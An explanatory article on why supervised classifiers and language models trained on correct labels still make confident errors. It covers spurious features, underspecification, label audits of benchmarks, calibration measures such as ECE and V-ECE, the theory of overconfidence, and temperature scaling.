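# Why supervised models trained on correct labels still give confident false outputs

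## What correct labels settle and what they leave open

In supervised learning, a program learns a rule from examples that each pair an input, such as a photograph, with a label that gives the answer. Supervised learning produces spam filters, image classifiers and medical risk scores, and language models learn in a closely related way when they predict the next word of a text. All of them make mistakes, sometimes assigning near-certainty to a wrong answer even when every label in the training data was correct.

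Take a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Someone collects 1,000 photographs and writes the animal's name against each. The model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. It turns a photograph into an answer, a loss function turns the mismatch between answer and label into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the average of those numbers falls. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, write this average, the training loss, as

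R_emp(h) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where h is a candidate rule, xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th photograph and its label, N is the number of examples and ℓ is the loss. The developer cares about something else: the expected loss over all the photographs the model will meet in use. The training loss is an estimate of that, and a sensible one only if future photographs come from the same population as the training ones, the training distribution. Even then it flatters the chosen rule, because training chose the rule for doing well on exactly these photographs.

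*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network learns to distinguish cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network reduces its training loss by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial image tagger on real photographs of cows. It tagged a cow on an alpine pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, "cow" was not among its five most confident tags, which were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". Those tags are all true of a cow on a beach, so the tagger missed the cow but didn't give a confident false output, and a few photographs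 prove little.

### What makes a label correct

A label is correct when it records the true class or outcome for its example. Finding the correct label is easy with cows, but it can take a good deal of work in other cases. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) needed to know which people released from Catalan prisons had reoffended within five years. A return to prison does not reliably show this, because courts are slow and some people go back for a crime they committed before their first sentence. They turned the legal rules into a labelling algorithm and revised it until its labels fully matched those of specialists in sentence enforcement.

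It is unclear whether some tasks have a single right answer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats human labels as measurements, which are subject to error, and offers a way to assess whether a task has one right answer for everybody or a separate one for each annotator. When the right answer varies by annotator, as with whether a joke is offensive, "all the labels are correct" has no fixed meaning.

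Even if every label is correct, each one gives only the target for one input, with no information about which inputs got into the training set. That selection can badly skew the mix of outcomes, as it did in the Catalan data. It takes five years to establish that someone has not reoffended, so among people released from 2015 to 2018, only the reoffenders had a usable label in time for training. By Singh and Castillo's counts, reoffenders make up about 55% of the training examples, compared with 29% in the 2019 test year.

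### Rules that fit the same labels

Suppose all 500 cows in the training set stand on grass and all 500 camels stand on sand. A rule based on the animal's shape and a rule based on the colour of the ground would both label every image correctly, so rechecking the labels cannot distinguish them. Only images of cows on sand or camels on grass can do that, and adding a few to the training set may not stop a model from using the ground as a cue. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, found that classifiers relied on the background even when shape alone fully determined the answer and the training data included all four combinations of animal and ground.

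*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different rules that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Its simplest example is the standard epidemic model, in which each infected person transmits the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for D days. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the case counts determine only this rate. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 days gives growth of 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. D'Amour and colleagues generated the data from the model itself, so the observations were accurate and the procedure could have learned the true rule. Yet parameter pairs that fitted the early weeks identically predicted peaks that differed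 by orders of magnitude, and which pair the procedure returned depended on the starting value of D.

The same happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test set was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but on heavily pixelated versions of the test images the standard deviation was 2.4 points. They also tested the copies on ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in unusual settings. Two copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary images from the classes that both test sets share, and on 50.9% of the ObjectNet images. Accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26%, which explains part of the increase in disagreement, since two wrong models can differ in many ways. Low accuracy less readily explains the spread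 on the pixelated images.

Still, different rules that fit the labels can give similar answers. Singh and Castillo gathered 78 scoring systems for predicting reoffending that were about equally accurate but gave the risk factors quite different weights. Two systems picked at random agreed on 91% of the people in the test year, and most disagreements were near the cut-off between the two predictions. Agreement was probably higher because the models had to satisfy extra constraints, such as never letting a risk factor lower the score, and because the people they scored came from the same prison system as the training data.

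Correct labels don't determine how a model answers on kinds of input that were missing from the training set. If the set had no photograph of a cow on a beach, the training loss has no term for one. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats this as a matter of definition, because the training objective measures loss only on data from the training distribution and so leaves performance on other distributions open. The model still returns an answer for the beach photograph, using whatever rule it learned for pasture and desert.

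### From scores to confidence

Before a classifier gives probabilities it computes a raw score for each class, the logit. Write z₁, …, z_K for the logits of K classes. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The model's answer is the class with the largest p, and its confidence is that largest p. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a single example is

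ℓ = −ln p_y

where y is the labelled class. If the model gives the labelled class a probability of 1, the loss is zero. As that probability approaches zero the loss grows without limit.

With horses added as a third class, suppose a photograph gets logits of 5 for cow, 1 for camel and 0 for horse. The exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so the probability of cow is 148.4 divided by their sum, or 97.6%. Doubling every logit raises that probability to 99.96%.

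| Logits (cow, camel, horse) | Confidence in "cow" | Loss if it is a cow | Loss if it is a camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 97.6% | 0.025 | 4.02 |
| 10, 2, 0 | 99.96% | 0.0004 | 8.00 |

Scaling up the logits has cut the probability the model gives to a non-cow from about one in 41 to about one in 2,600, though the photograph and the ranking of the classes are the same. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) note in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that multiplying all the logits by one positive constant never changes the predicted class. A classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't limit how large its logits can be, and their size sets its confidence. Softmax also makes the probabilities of the available classes sum to one even when none of them fits, as when a classifier with only cow, camel and horse classes is given a photograph of a tractor.

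Given enough data, the loss pushes the model's probabilities towards the true ones. Suppose fog hides most of the animal in 100 photographs that the model can't tell apart, and 70 show cows and 30 show camels. If the model gives "cow" the probability p and "camel" the rest, the average loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. Guo and colleagues cite the general result that expected cross-entropy is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones for each input.

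A real training set, however, usually holds one copy of the foggy scene, labelled "cow", rather than 100. The loss for that photograph is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to "cow". The loss keeps falling until p reaches 1, and a flexible enough model can push the probability of the correct label towards 1 for every training photograph. The label correctly records that the animal was a cow, but the figure of 70% appears nowhere in the data. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, observe that a classifier whose outputs are all close to 0 or 1 is overconfident unless the input very nearly determines the answer.

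### Where the remaining error comes from

Learning theory splits up the error that a trained model is left with. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, start from the Bayes risk, the lowest expected loss that any rule at all could reach, and bound the average excess over it:

expected loss − Bayes risk ≤ approximation error + 2 × estimation error + optimisation error

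The middle term is called statistical error. Optimisation error is the error that remains when the training algorithm stops short of the best fit to the training data.

Approximation error arises when the model class cannot express the right rule. A classifier that can use only the average colour of a photograph cannot represent a hump, even with a million more training photographs.

Estimation error comes from having too few examples. In a set of ten photographs, the three brown animals might happen to be camels. "Brown means camel" then fits perfectly, but a few hundred more photographs from the same source would refute it. (Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this "approximation uncertainty" and use "model uncertainty" for the limits of the model class, which can confuse readers comparing papers.) Some facts follow no rule that more examples could reveal. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025),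 in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give birthdays as an example: other people's birthdays don't help a model predict one that is missing from the training text. Their analysis shows that well-trained language models will produce errors even if the training text contains none.

Irreducible uncertainty is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known, and the Bayes risk measures it. In the fog, the best possible rule answers "cow" and is wrong 30% of the time. This uncertainty is irreducible only for a given input, since a second photograph from the side, with the hump in view, would identify the animal. The Catalan study probably contains a good deal of irreducible uncertainty. A simple points-based score and a much more flexible method built from decision trees both reached about 70% balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on reoffenders and on everyone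 else. The most likely reason that such different models performed about equally well is that the 43 recorded facts about each person do not determine whether that person will reoffend, although the skewed mix of training examples may account for some of the shortfall.

Every term in that inequality refers to a single distribution, so the inequality doesn't cover distribution shift, a difference between the training distribution and the inputs the model receives in use. Even if all three terms were zero, there would be no guarantee about the beach. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) describes the problem with two joint distributions of inputs and labels, one for the source of the training data and one for the place of use. The inputs may change, the answer for a given input may change, or both.

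Beery and colleagues trained a network on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten sites in the American Southwest, using species labels from biologists. The network misclassified 19% of animal images taken at the same sites on other days, and 41% of those from nine new sites in the same region. The overall mix of species was similar across the two groups of sites, so they think it is unlikely to explain the higher error rate.

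### Errors, confident errors and overconfidence

A wrong answer, a wrong answer with high confidence, and a model that is overconfident on average are three different things, though people often confuse them. A classifier that answers "camel" at 55% for a cow in fog is wrong, but 55% may still be about the right probability. A confident error is a wrong answer whose confidence exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, so the choice of threshold determines which errors count. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two misclassified ImageNet photographs, one classified as "typewriter keyboard" at 83% and the other as "stone wall" at 88%. Both are confident errors at a threshold of 80%, but neither is at 90%.

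Overconfidence is a property of a set of answers. Bai and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to answers that are right 80% of the time. A calibrated model, whose confidence matches its accuracy, still makes confident errors. Among 1,000 answers at 99% confidence, it should get about ten wrong. Conversely, a model that is right 60% of the time at 70% confidence, and is never more confident than that, is overconfident but makes no confident errors if the threshold is 90%.

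An average can also hide the failure that matters most. Suppose the cow-and-camel classifier labels 1,000 test photographs, each with 95% confidence. It gets all 950 ordinary photographs right and all 50 photographs of cows on sand wrong. Its 95% accuracy equals its confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. Yet it is confidently wrong about every cow on sand, so a farmer who keeps cattle on a beach would get only wrong answers.

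## Checking the labels and measuring the confident errors

A test counts an answer as wrong when it differs from the test example's label. If that label is wrong, the test counts a correct answer given with 99% confidence as a confident error. This can happen even when the training labels are correct, because the test labels may come from other people or another procedure. The first step in diagnosing confident errors is therefore to recheck the labels of the failed cases.

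### What label audits found

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used trained models to flag examples whose labels looked improbable, then showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. About half of the flagged examples failed this check. The error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for the sketches of QuickDraw. The true rates are probably higher, since nobody checked the examples the models had not flagged.

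That audit's estimate for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which most researchers use as a test set, was 5.8%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled every image from scratch in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found about 12% of the labels wrong. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Some corrections took research. One "Saharan horned viper" turned out to be a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake, after a reverse image search led to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

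Among failed cases the share of wrong labels is much higher. Haolin Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, picked out the 1,892 validation images that all 66 of a set of ImageNet classifiers got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61% had a wrong label, against 11.1% of all images. The relation is simple:

θ = π · c / f

Here π is the share of all images that are wrongly labelled, f is the share of all images that every classifier fails, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that every classifier fails, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the images that every classifier fails. With π at 11.1%, f at 3.8% and θ at 61%, c is about 21%. Among correctly labelled images, the share that every classifier fails is under 2%.

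Another 26% of those unanimous failures had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which no classifier named anything present. A single model's failures will probably include a smaller share of wrong labels. One ResNet-50 failed on a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels. The figures also depend on who does the relabelling. Guo compared two relabellings of ImageNet and found that they agreed on only 86% of images about whether the original label was right.

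With language models, the grader (the program that compares an answer with the reference answer) can also be wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review apparent errors on six sets of physics problems. They traced 194 of 308 to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. They could not count grader errors for two of the sets. In one case the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the grader gave no credit, although this equals the reference answer, √6·P/18.

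Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised parts of fifteen older tests for language models. In most of them, bad labels or badly written questions accounted for more than half of the failures. But models still made real errors on easy questions. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the earlier one more than 85% of the time.

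Checking labels only where the model failed overstates its accuracy, because some of its successes may match a wrong label. Guo rescored the best of 103 classifiers on part of ImageNet-Hard, a test set built from images that an earlier model could not classify. Adding the correct classes to the accepted answers, while still accepting the old labels, raised its accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only classes that appear in the picture raised it from 64.3% to 65.3% on the images that contain any valid class. Under this stricter scoring, 26% of the classifier's errors became correct, but 13% of its successes became errors.

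It therefore helps to mix some successes in with the failures and hide which is which. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes such an audit of 612 medical exam questions, 60 of them drawn from those that all twelve tested models had solved. The auditor, a language model, chose its own answer before rating the official one and did not see the tested models' answers. A second reviewer was then told to defend the official answer. Of 136 objections, 125 survived, and removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. A model auditor can make the same mistakes as the tested models, so a specialist should still confirm the objections that matter.

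### Inputs on which experts disagree

For some failed cases, even a careful expert couldn't say whether the label is right or wrong. If seven out of ten radiologists call a shadow a tumour, a majority vote labels it "tumour" and discards the three dissenting opinions. A model that gives "tumour" a probability of 99% then scores better than one that gives it 70%, although 70% matches the radiologists' split.

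In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated three artificial clusters of points. The class was certain in two clusters and split 70 to 30 in the third. They trained a network on the majority labels, then adjusted its confidence by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by the same number. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority labels, but increased it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn in the true proportions.

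The same thing happens with real disagreement. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) used pairs of sentences for which 100 people had judged whether one followed from the other. They built an ideal classifier that reproduced the split of votes exactly. Its top answer always matched the majority, but its average confidence was only about 75%, so the gap between its accuracy and its confidence was 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, had a gap of 0.14, so it was better calibrated by this measure.

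Such inputs belong in a separate group, scored against the full split of votes. The size of that group needs reporting too, because a large group can leave the result very uncertain. In one of Guo's audits, the annotator could not decide on 60 of 200 images, and the share of wrong labels could be anywhere from 7% to 37% depending on how one counts those 60. Cases that are merely hard to predict should stay in the main group. Whether a released prisoner will reoffend may be hard to predict, for example, but the record eventually shows a single outcome.

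### Comparing confidence with accuracy

With the labels settled, the next step is to measure how far confidence exceeds accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so the usual method sorts them into bins. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal show overconfidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

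ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Bₘ is the set of answers in bin m, |Bₘ| is how many it holds, N is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers:

| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 65% | −5 points | 1.0 point |
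| 70–90% | 400 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 90–100% | 400 | 98% | 93% | +5 points | 2.0 points |

The ECE is 3 points. Because the formula takes absolute values, the ECE doesn't show that the model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the highest. Bai and colleagues keep the sign by defining the error at a given confidence as confidence minus accuracy, so a positive number means overconfidence. The top bin matters most for confident errors. It has 400 answers at 98% confidence, so 8 should be wrong, but 28 are wrong.

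Bins can also hide errors. Suppose half of the middle bin has a confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 85%, while the other half has a confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 75%. The two errors cancel within the bin. Splitting it at 80% confidence raises the ECE from 3 to 7 points, even though the model and its answers are the same. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *h-calibration* that zero error under one choice of bins does not guarantee a small error under another.

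Narrower bins bring a different problem: each holds fewer answers, so its accuracy is noisier. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, its accuracy on them will typically be two or three points above or below 90%. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. ECE therefore tends to come out too high, and it is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model.

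### Separating overconfidence from underconfidence

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proposes an estimator that needs no bins. It uses four fifths of the test answers to fit a correction, a function that turns the model's stated probability into a better estimate. It then applies the correction to the remaining fifth, and repeats both steps until it has covered every answer.

For a classifier with two classes, V-ECE uses only the direction of the correction. Let p be the confidence of an answer, and let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the correction lowers p, V-ECE adds p − c to an overconfidence total, and if the correction raises p, it adds c − p to an underconfidence total. Dividing each total by the number of answers gives the overconfidence and underconfidence parts, and their sum is the estimated calibration error.

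Suppose all 400 answers in the table's top bin have a confidence of exactly 98%, and the correction lowers the confidence of every one. The 372 right answers each add −0.02 and the 28 wrong ones each add 0.98, for a total of 20. Dividing by 1,000 answers gives 2 points of overconfidence, the same as the bin's contribution to ECE.

V-ECE scores the correction on answers that weren't used to fit it, so on average a poor correction lowers the estimate rather than raising it. Berta and colleagues tested this on 176 real two-class classifiers, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true calibration error. V-ECE typically recovered 84% of that error. Most methods that fit and measure on the same answers, as ordinary binning does, overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the trials. V-ECE is less clearly the best choice for ranking models. Several older estimators ranked the two-class models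 more accurately, probably because an upward bias shared by all the models doesn't change their order.

### Expected errors and excess errors

Suppose a classifier has given 10,000 answers at 99% confidence and 400 of them are wrong. A calibrated model would get about 100 wrong. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the other 300, because if the answers are independent, the number of errors should vary by only about √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or roughly 10. A small test is much less informative, because with 200 answers at 99% confidence, a calibrated model would make two errors on average and four or more about one time in seven.

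The label audit has to come before this subtraction. If 250 of the 400 apparent errors were correct answers with wrong test labels, and every answer marked correct was in fact correct, 150 errors would remain and the excess would be 50.

If the expected 100 errors are too many, the system can abstain, by declining to answer or passing the case to a person, or it can use better information, such as a second photograph. Abstention works poorly here because all 10,000 answers have the same confidence, so a threshold cannot separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

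Lowering the confidence of all these answers to 96% would make confidence match accuracy, but the same 400 answers would still be wrong. The cause of the excess still has to be found. Because the 100 expected and 300 excess errors are only counts, nobody can tell which of the 400 errors are the excess ones, so the search has to look for conditions under which errors become more common.

### The order of tests

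Confident errors should first be measured on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Distribution shift can't explain an excess of them there, so the likely cause is overconfidence on familiar inputs. If the excess appears only in use, the most likely cause is a change in the inputs. A good result on held-out data doesn't rule out reliance on spurious features. If nearly all the cows in the training set stand on grass, nearly all the held-out cows will too, so a model that relies on the grass can still do well.

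The next test is to compare accuracy across subgroups of the same data. If errors cluster where the background doesn't match the animal, the model is probably using the background. If they cluster in a rare kind of picture with no such mismatch, the model may have had too few examples of that kind. Volkov and colleagues give a breakdown for ImageNet photographs with a single correct class. EfficientNetV2, a standard classifier, scored 88.8% overall but 79.0% on toys, drawings and other imitations of the real object. Its accuracy also fell by 6.7 points on objects that a viewer can identify only by reading text in the picture, while the accuracy of SigLIP2, a model that links images with language, rose by 7.4 points. So a low score for a subgroup needn't mean that its pictures are hard for every model.

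Anyone who tries enough subgroups will find one with a high error rate by chance. To guard against this, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, take a yes/no property, such as whether the input is long, and shuffle it among the examples while keeping the group sizes fixed. This shows how large a difference in error rates arises by chance. In samples from two public tests of language models, another search method found groups with high error rates, but the shuffling check confirmed none of the properties they had chosen to examine. The models could still have had weak spots involving other properties.

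New sources and altered inputs come last because they take more work to collect or make. A higher error rate at a new source points to distribution shift, as with the wildlife cameras of Beery and colleagues. Confidence that matched accuracy on the old source may not match it on the new one. A new source usually changes many things at once, so altered inputs help narrow down the cause. If moving the same cow from grass to sand changes the answer, the background is a spurious feature. If the model stays confident on a picture unlike anything in its training data, such as a tractor, the problem is extrapolation.

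New test sets need their own label audits. Volkov and colleagues took images on which two strong models agreed, and compared how often the label contradicted the models in ImageNet and in six test sets modelled on it. Contradictions were 1.7 to 5.8 times as common in the newer sets. At least 2,861 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch are mislabelled, assuming the two models are about as reliable on them as on ImageNet. Wrong labels may therefore account for some of the apparent effect of testing a model on images from a new source.

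## Finding and correcting overconfidence on familiar inputs

If a classifier makes too many confident errors on held-out data from its training source, and the errors remain after the labels are rechecked, training has probably made its confidence higher than its accuracy. This can happen even in a model with a single weight.

### Why the weights keep growing

Let x measure how far an animal's back rises in the middle, on a scale where the training set has one camel at x = +1 and one cow at x = −1. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers that give probabilities, uses the formula

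P(camel | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x))

where w is the weight that training has to find. This is the softmax of two logits, w·x for camel and 0 for cow. Both training examples have the same loss, ln(1 + exp(−w)), which shrinks as w grows.

| Weight | Training loss | Confidence on the two training examples | Confidence in "camel" at x = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 73% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.127 | 88% | 65% |
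| 5 | 0.0067 | 99.3% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 99.995% | 95% |

Any positive weight classifies both animals correctly, so increasing it changes only the model's confidence. The training set has no animal at 0.3 that would limit the model's confidence there. If 65% of animals with that measurement are camels, a weight of 2 gives the right probability and a weight of 10 overstates it by 30 percentage points.

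Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Starting from zero with a step size of 1, it reaches a weight of 2 after 8 steps and a weight of 10 after about 22,000. The steps shrink but never stop, because no finite weight minimises the loss.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves this for any number of weights. The proof covers linearly separable training sets, where some weights w* give a weighted sum of the inputs that is positive for every example of one class and negative for every example of the other. From any finite weights, a small move in the direction of w* pushes every example's score further towards its correct side, which lowers every term of the loss. The slope of the loss is therefore never zero at finite weights. But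 gradient descent with a small enough step size always approaches a slope of zero, so the weights must grow without limit.

Soudry and colleagues also found how fast the weights grow. After t steps they are roughly ŵ · log t, where ŵ points in the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the direction of the weights settles much more slowly. Extra training can therefore keep improving the boundary between the classes, and with it the model's answers, long after every training example is right. The same training also inflates the model's confidence.

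The weight stops growing if the classes overlap. Suppose nine of ten animals at +1 are camels and one is a cow with an unusual back, while nine of ten at −1 are cows and one is a camel. All the labels are correct, but no weight gets every example right. The loss is lowest at w = ln 9, or about 2.2, where the model gives "camel" a probability of 90% at +1.

Large models seldom have this protection. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that a linear model with at least as many input features as training examples can separate the classes almost regardless of the labels. This works if no example's features are a weighted sum of the others'. The model can then reproduce every label exactly, even when the true probabilities are far from 0 or 1.

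### Overconfidence with plenty of data

Separable data are not the only cause. Bai and colleagues proved that logistic regression is overconfident even when it has the right form and many more examples than weights. With n examples and d weights, their result for any probability p between 0.5 and 1 is approximately

p − P(y = 1 | the model gives p) ≈ C_p · d/n

where C_p is a positive number that depends on p. Doubling the number of examples roughly halves the overconfidence.

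The theorem assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with independent features, and that the true probability is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the inputs, so the model could in principle be exactly right. It also assumes that training minimises the loss without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), and that n and d both grow towards infinity while d/n approaches a small constant. The last assumption matters because, if d stays fixed while n grows, classical statistics predicts that a given model is about as likely to be underconfident as overconfident.

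Estimation error causes this overconfidence. Each fitted weight is a little off, and together these errors tend to turn the weight vector away from the true one and make it longer. The extra length enlarges the logits without adding any information about the class. Suppose the true weight vector has length 1, the fitted one has length 1.2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. A confidence of 90% corresponds to a fitted logit of 2.2. By Bai and colleagues' formula, the true logit for such inputs averages 2.2 × 0.9 / 1.2 = 1.65, with some spread around it, so answers given with 90% confidence are right about 83% of the time.

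In a simulation with 2,000 examples and 100 weights, the fitted model was overconfident at every confidence level. Bai and colleagues then kept 100 weights and varied the ratio of weights to examples, d/n, from 0.01 to 0.25. The average results closely matched their theoretical prediction, so the theorem is useful at these sizes even though it describes an infinite limit. They also fitted logistic regression to 25,000 small photographs in five classes, each described by 3,072 pixel values. The model was overconfident on the true labels, and more so on artificial labels that they drew from a fitted model to ensure that the form logistic regression assumes was correct. Overconfidence therefore doesn't seem to require Gaussian inputs.

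Overconfidence isn't inevitable, however. The logistic curve flattens steadily as the score rises above zero, and Bai and colleagues proved that any curve with this property leads to overconfidence when d/n is small enough. They then built a counterexample from a curve that is very close to

σ(z) = 1/2 + (z − sin z) / 4π, for z between −2π and 2π

A model can be underconfident if its curve gets steeper as z moves away from zero. In simulation, this underconfidence was weak and appeared only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51. Overconfidence is still the expected result for an ordinary logistic model.

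In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) fitted logistic regression to labels generated from the probit curve, which resembles the logistic curve, so the model's form was slightly wrong. With more data, the overconfidence at 75% confidence fell to about 0.1 points and stayed there. Real data never fit a model's form exactly, so some overconfidence is likely to remain, though the amount in this case is too small to matter.

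With fewer than about 2.4 examples per weight, the training set was separable and the same model's weights grew without limit. The only inputs that still received 75% confidence were almost on the boundary between the classes, where the true probability is about 50%, so the model was overconfident by about 25 points at that level.

### Measurements on neural networks

Guo and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2017. Their best-known example is a Wide ResNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Its average confidence was 87%, but its accuracy was 72%. When they trained networks of different sizes, calibration error grew with both depth and width, though they did not claim to have shown that depth or width caused the error.

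One of their training curves shows how the gap can develop. Partway through training, a 110-layer network's loss on test images began to rise while its error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further by becoming more confident, as in the two-animal example. It then also becomes more confident on test images, including those it misclassifies.

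Those networks are no longer current, and results differ for earlier and later ones. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) recount in *The Calibration Generalization Gap* that Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found networks reasonably calibrated in 2005, and that Minderer and colleagues said the same in 2021 of the networks then current. More recent image classifiers even tend to be underconfident on familiar data.

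Carrell and colleagues suggest that these results differ because the networks overfitted to different degrees. In their experiments, networks were almost perfectly calibrated on their own training examples, even when they still got many of those wrong. The difference in calibration error between test and training data was never larger than the difference in error rate. If both patterns hold, then roughly

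calibration error on test data ≤ test error rate − training error rate

Carrell and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a type of image network, to tell cars from trucks using the same 10,000 images repeatedly. Early on it got more than 20% of test images wrong, but its calibration error was below 5%. After about 1,000 batches it became overconfident, and by 4,000 its training error was close to zero and its calibration error on test images was close to its error rate. The calibration error could then hardly rise further, since a model that is 100% confident in every answer has a calibration error equal to its error rate. In a second run the network saw new images throughout training, and its calibration error stayed at or below about 5%. The images and labels both came from other networks, so some labels were probably wrong. They stress that the inequality is an observed pattern with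 exceptions.

Still, the gap between training and held-out error gives a quick check. If a model has an error rate of 3% on its training data and 5% on held-out data, overconfidence should account for no more than about 2 points of the held-out error. If the rates are 0% and 28%, it could account for a great deal, and measuring the calibration error is the next step.

Chidambaram and Ge (2023) examined confidence near training examples in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*. They trained a ResNeXt-50 network on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes. On the training images, its largest logit averaged 14.6 and its second largest 0.4. An image with those logits gets a confidence above 99.999%. Their analysis assumes that the logit for the labelled class changes little within a small distance of a training image, and they report experiments that support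 this. If the assumption holds, a new image close enough to a training image gets a near-certain answer even if that answer has only a 70% chance of being correct.

Networks trained from scratch still give very high confidence. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from being copied, reports a median confidence above 99.999% for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and of 99.4% for a deeper one on CIFAR-100. Confidence varied widely between images. On CIFAR-100, the gap between the two largest logits was under 0.7 for a tenth of the images, which limits confidence to 67%, and above 15 for another tenth. A high median doesn't prove overconfidence, because the network might be right about nearly all the images in the upper half.

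### Temperature scaling

The usual correction for overconfidence on familiar inputs takes a trained model and divides all its logits by one number, the temperature T. Take a photograph with a logit of 4 for camel and 0 for cow. At T = 1 the logits stay as they are, and the confidence in "camel" is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) = 98.2%

At T = 2 the logits become 2 and 0, and the confidence is

e² / (e² + 1) = 88.1%

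Higher temperatures bring it closer to 50%, and temperatures below 1 raise it towards 100%.

To choose T, a developer needs a calibration set of labelled examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training. The developer computes the logits for each example and, without changing the model, finds the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy. Suppose the calibration set has 100 photographs, all with a gap of 4 between the two logits, and the model classifies 88 of them correctly. The average cross-entropy is 0.50 at T = 1 and 0.37 at T = 2. It is lowest almost exactly at T = 2, where confidence matches accuracy. In a real calibration set the gaps vary, but the developer still chooses one T for all the examples. The developer then applies that T to every new input and measures calibration again on examples not used to choose it.

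The calibration set has to be separate from the training set. A network that has fitted its training examples perfectly is right about all of them, so calibrating on those examples would not lower its confidence.

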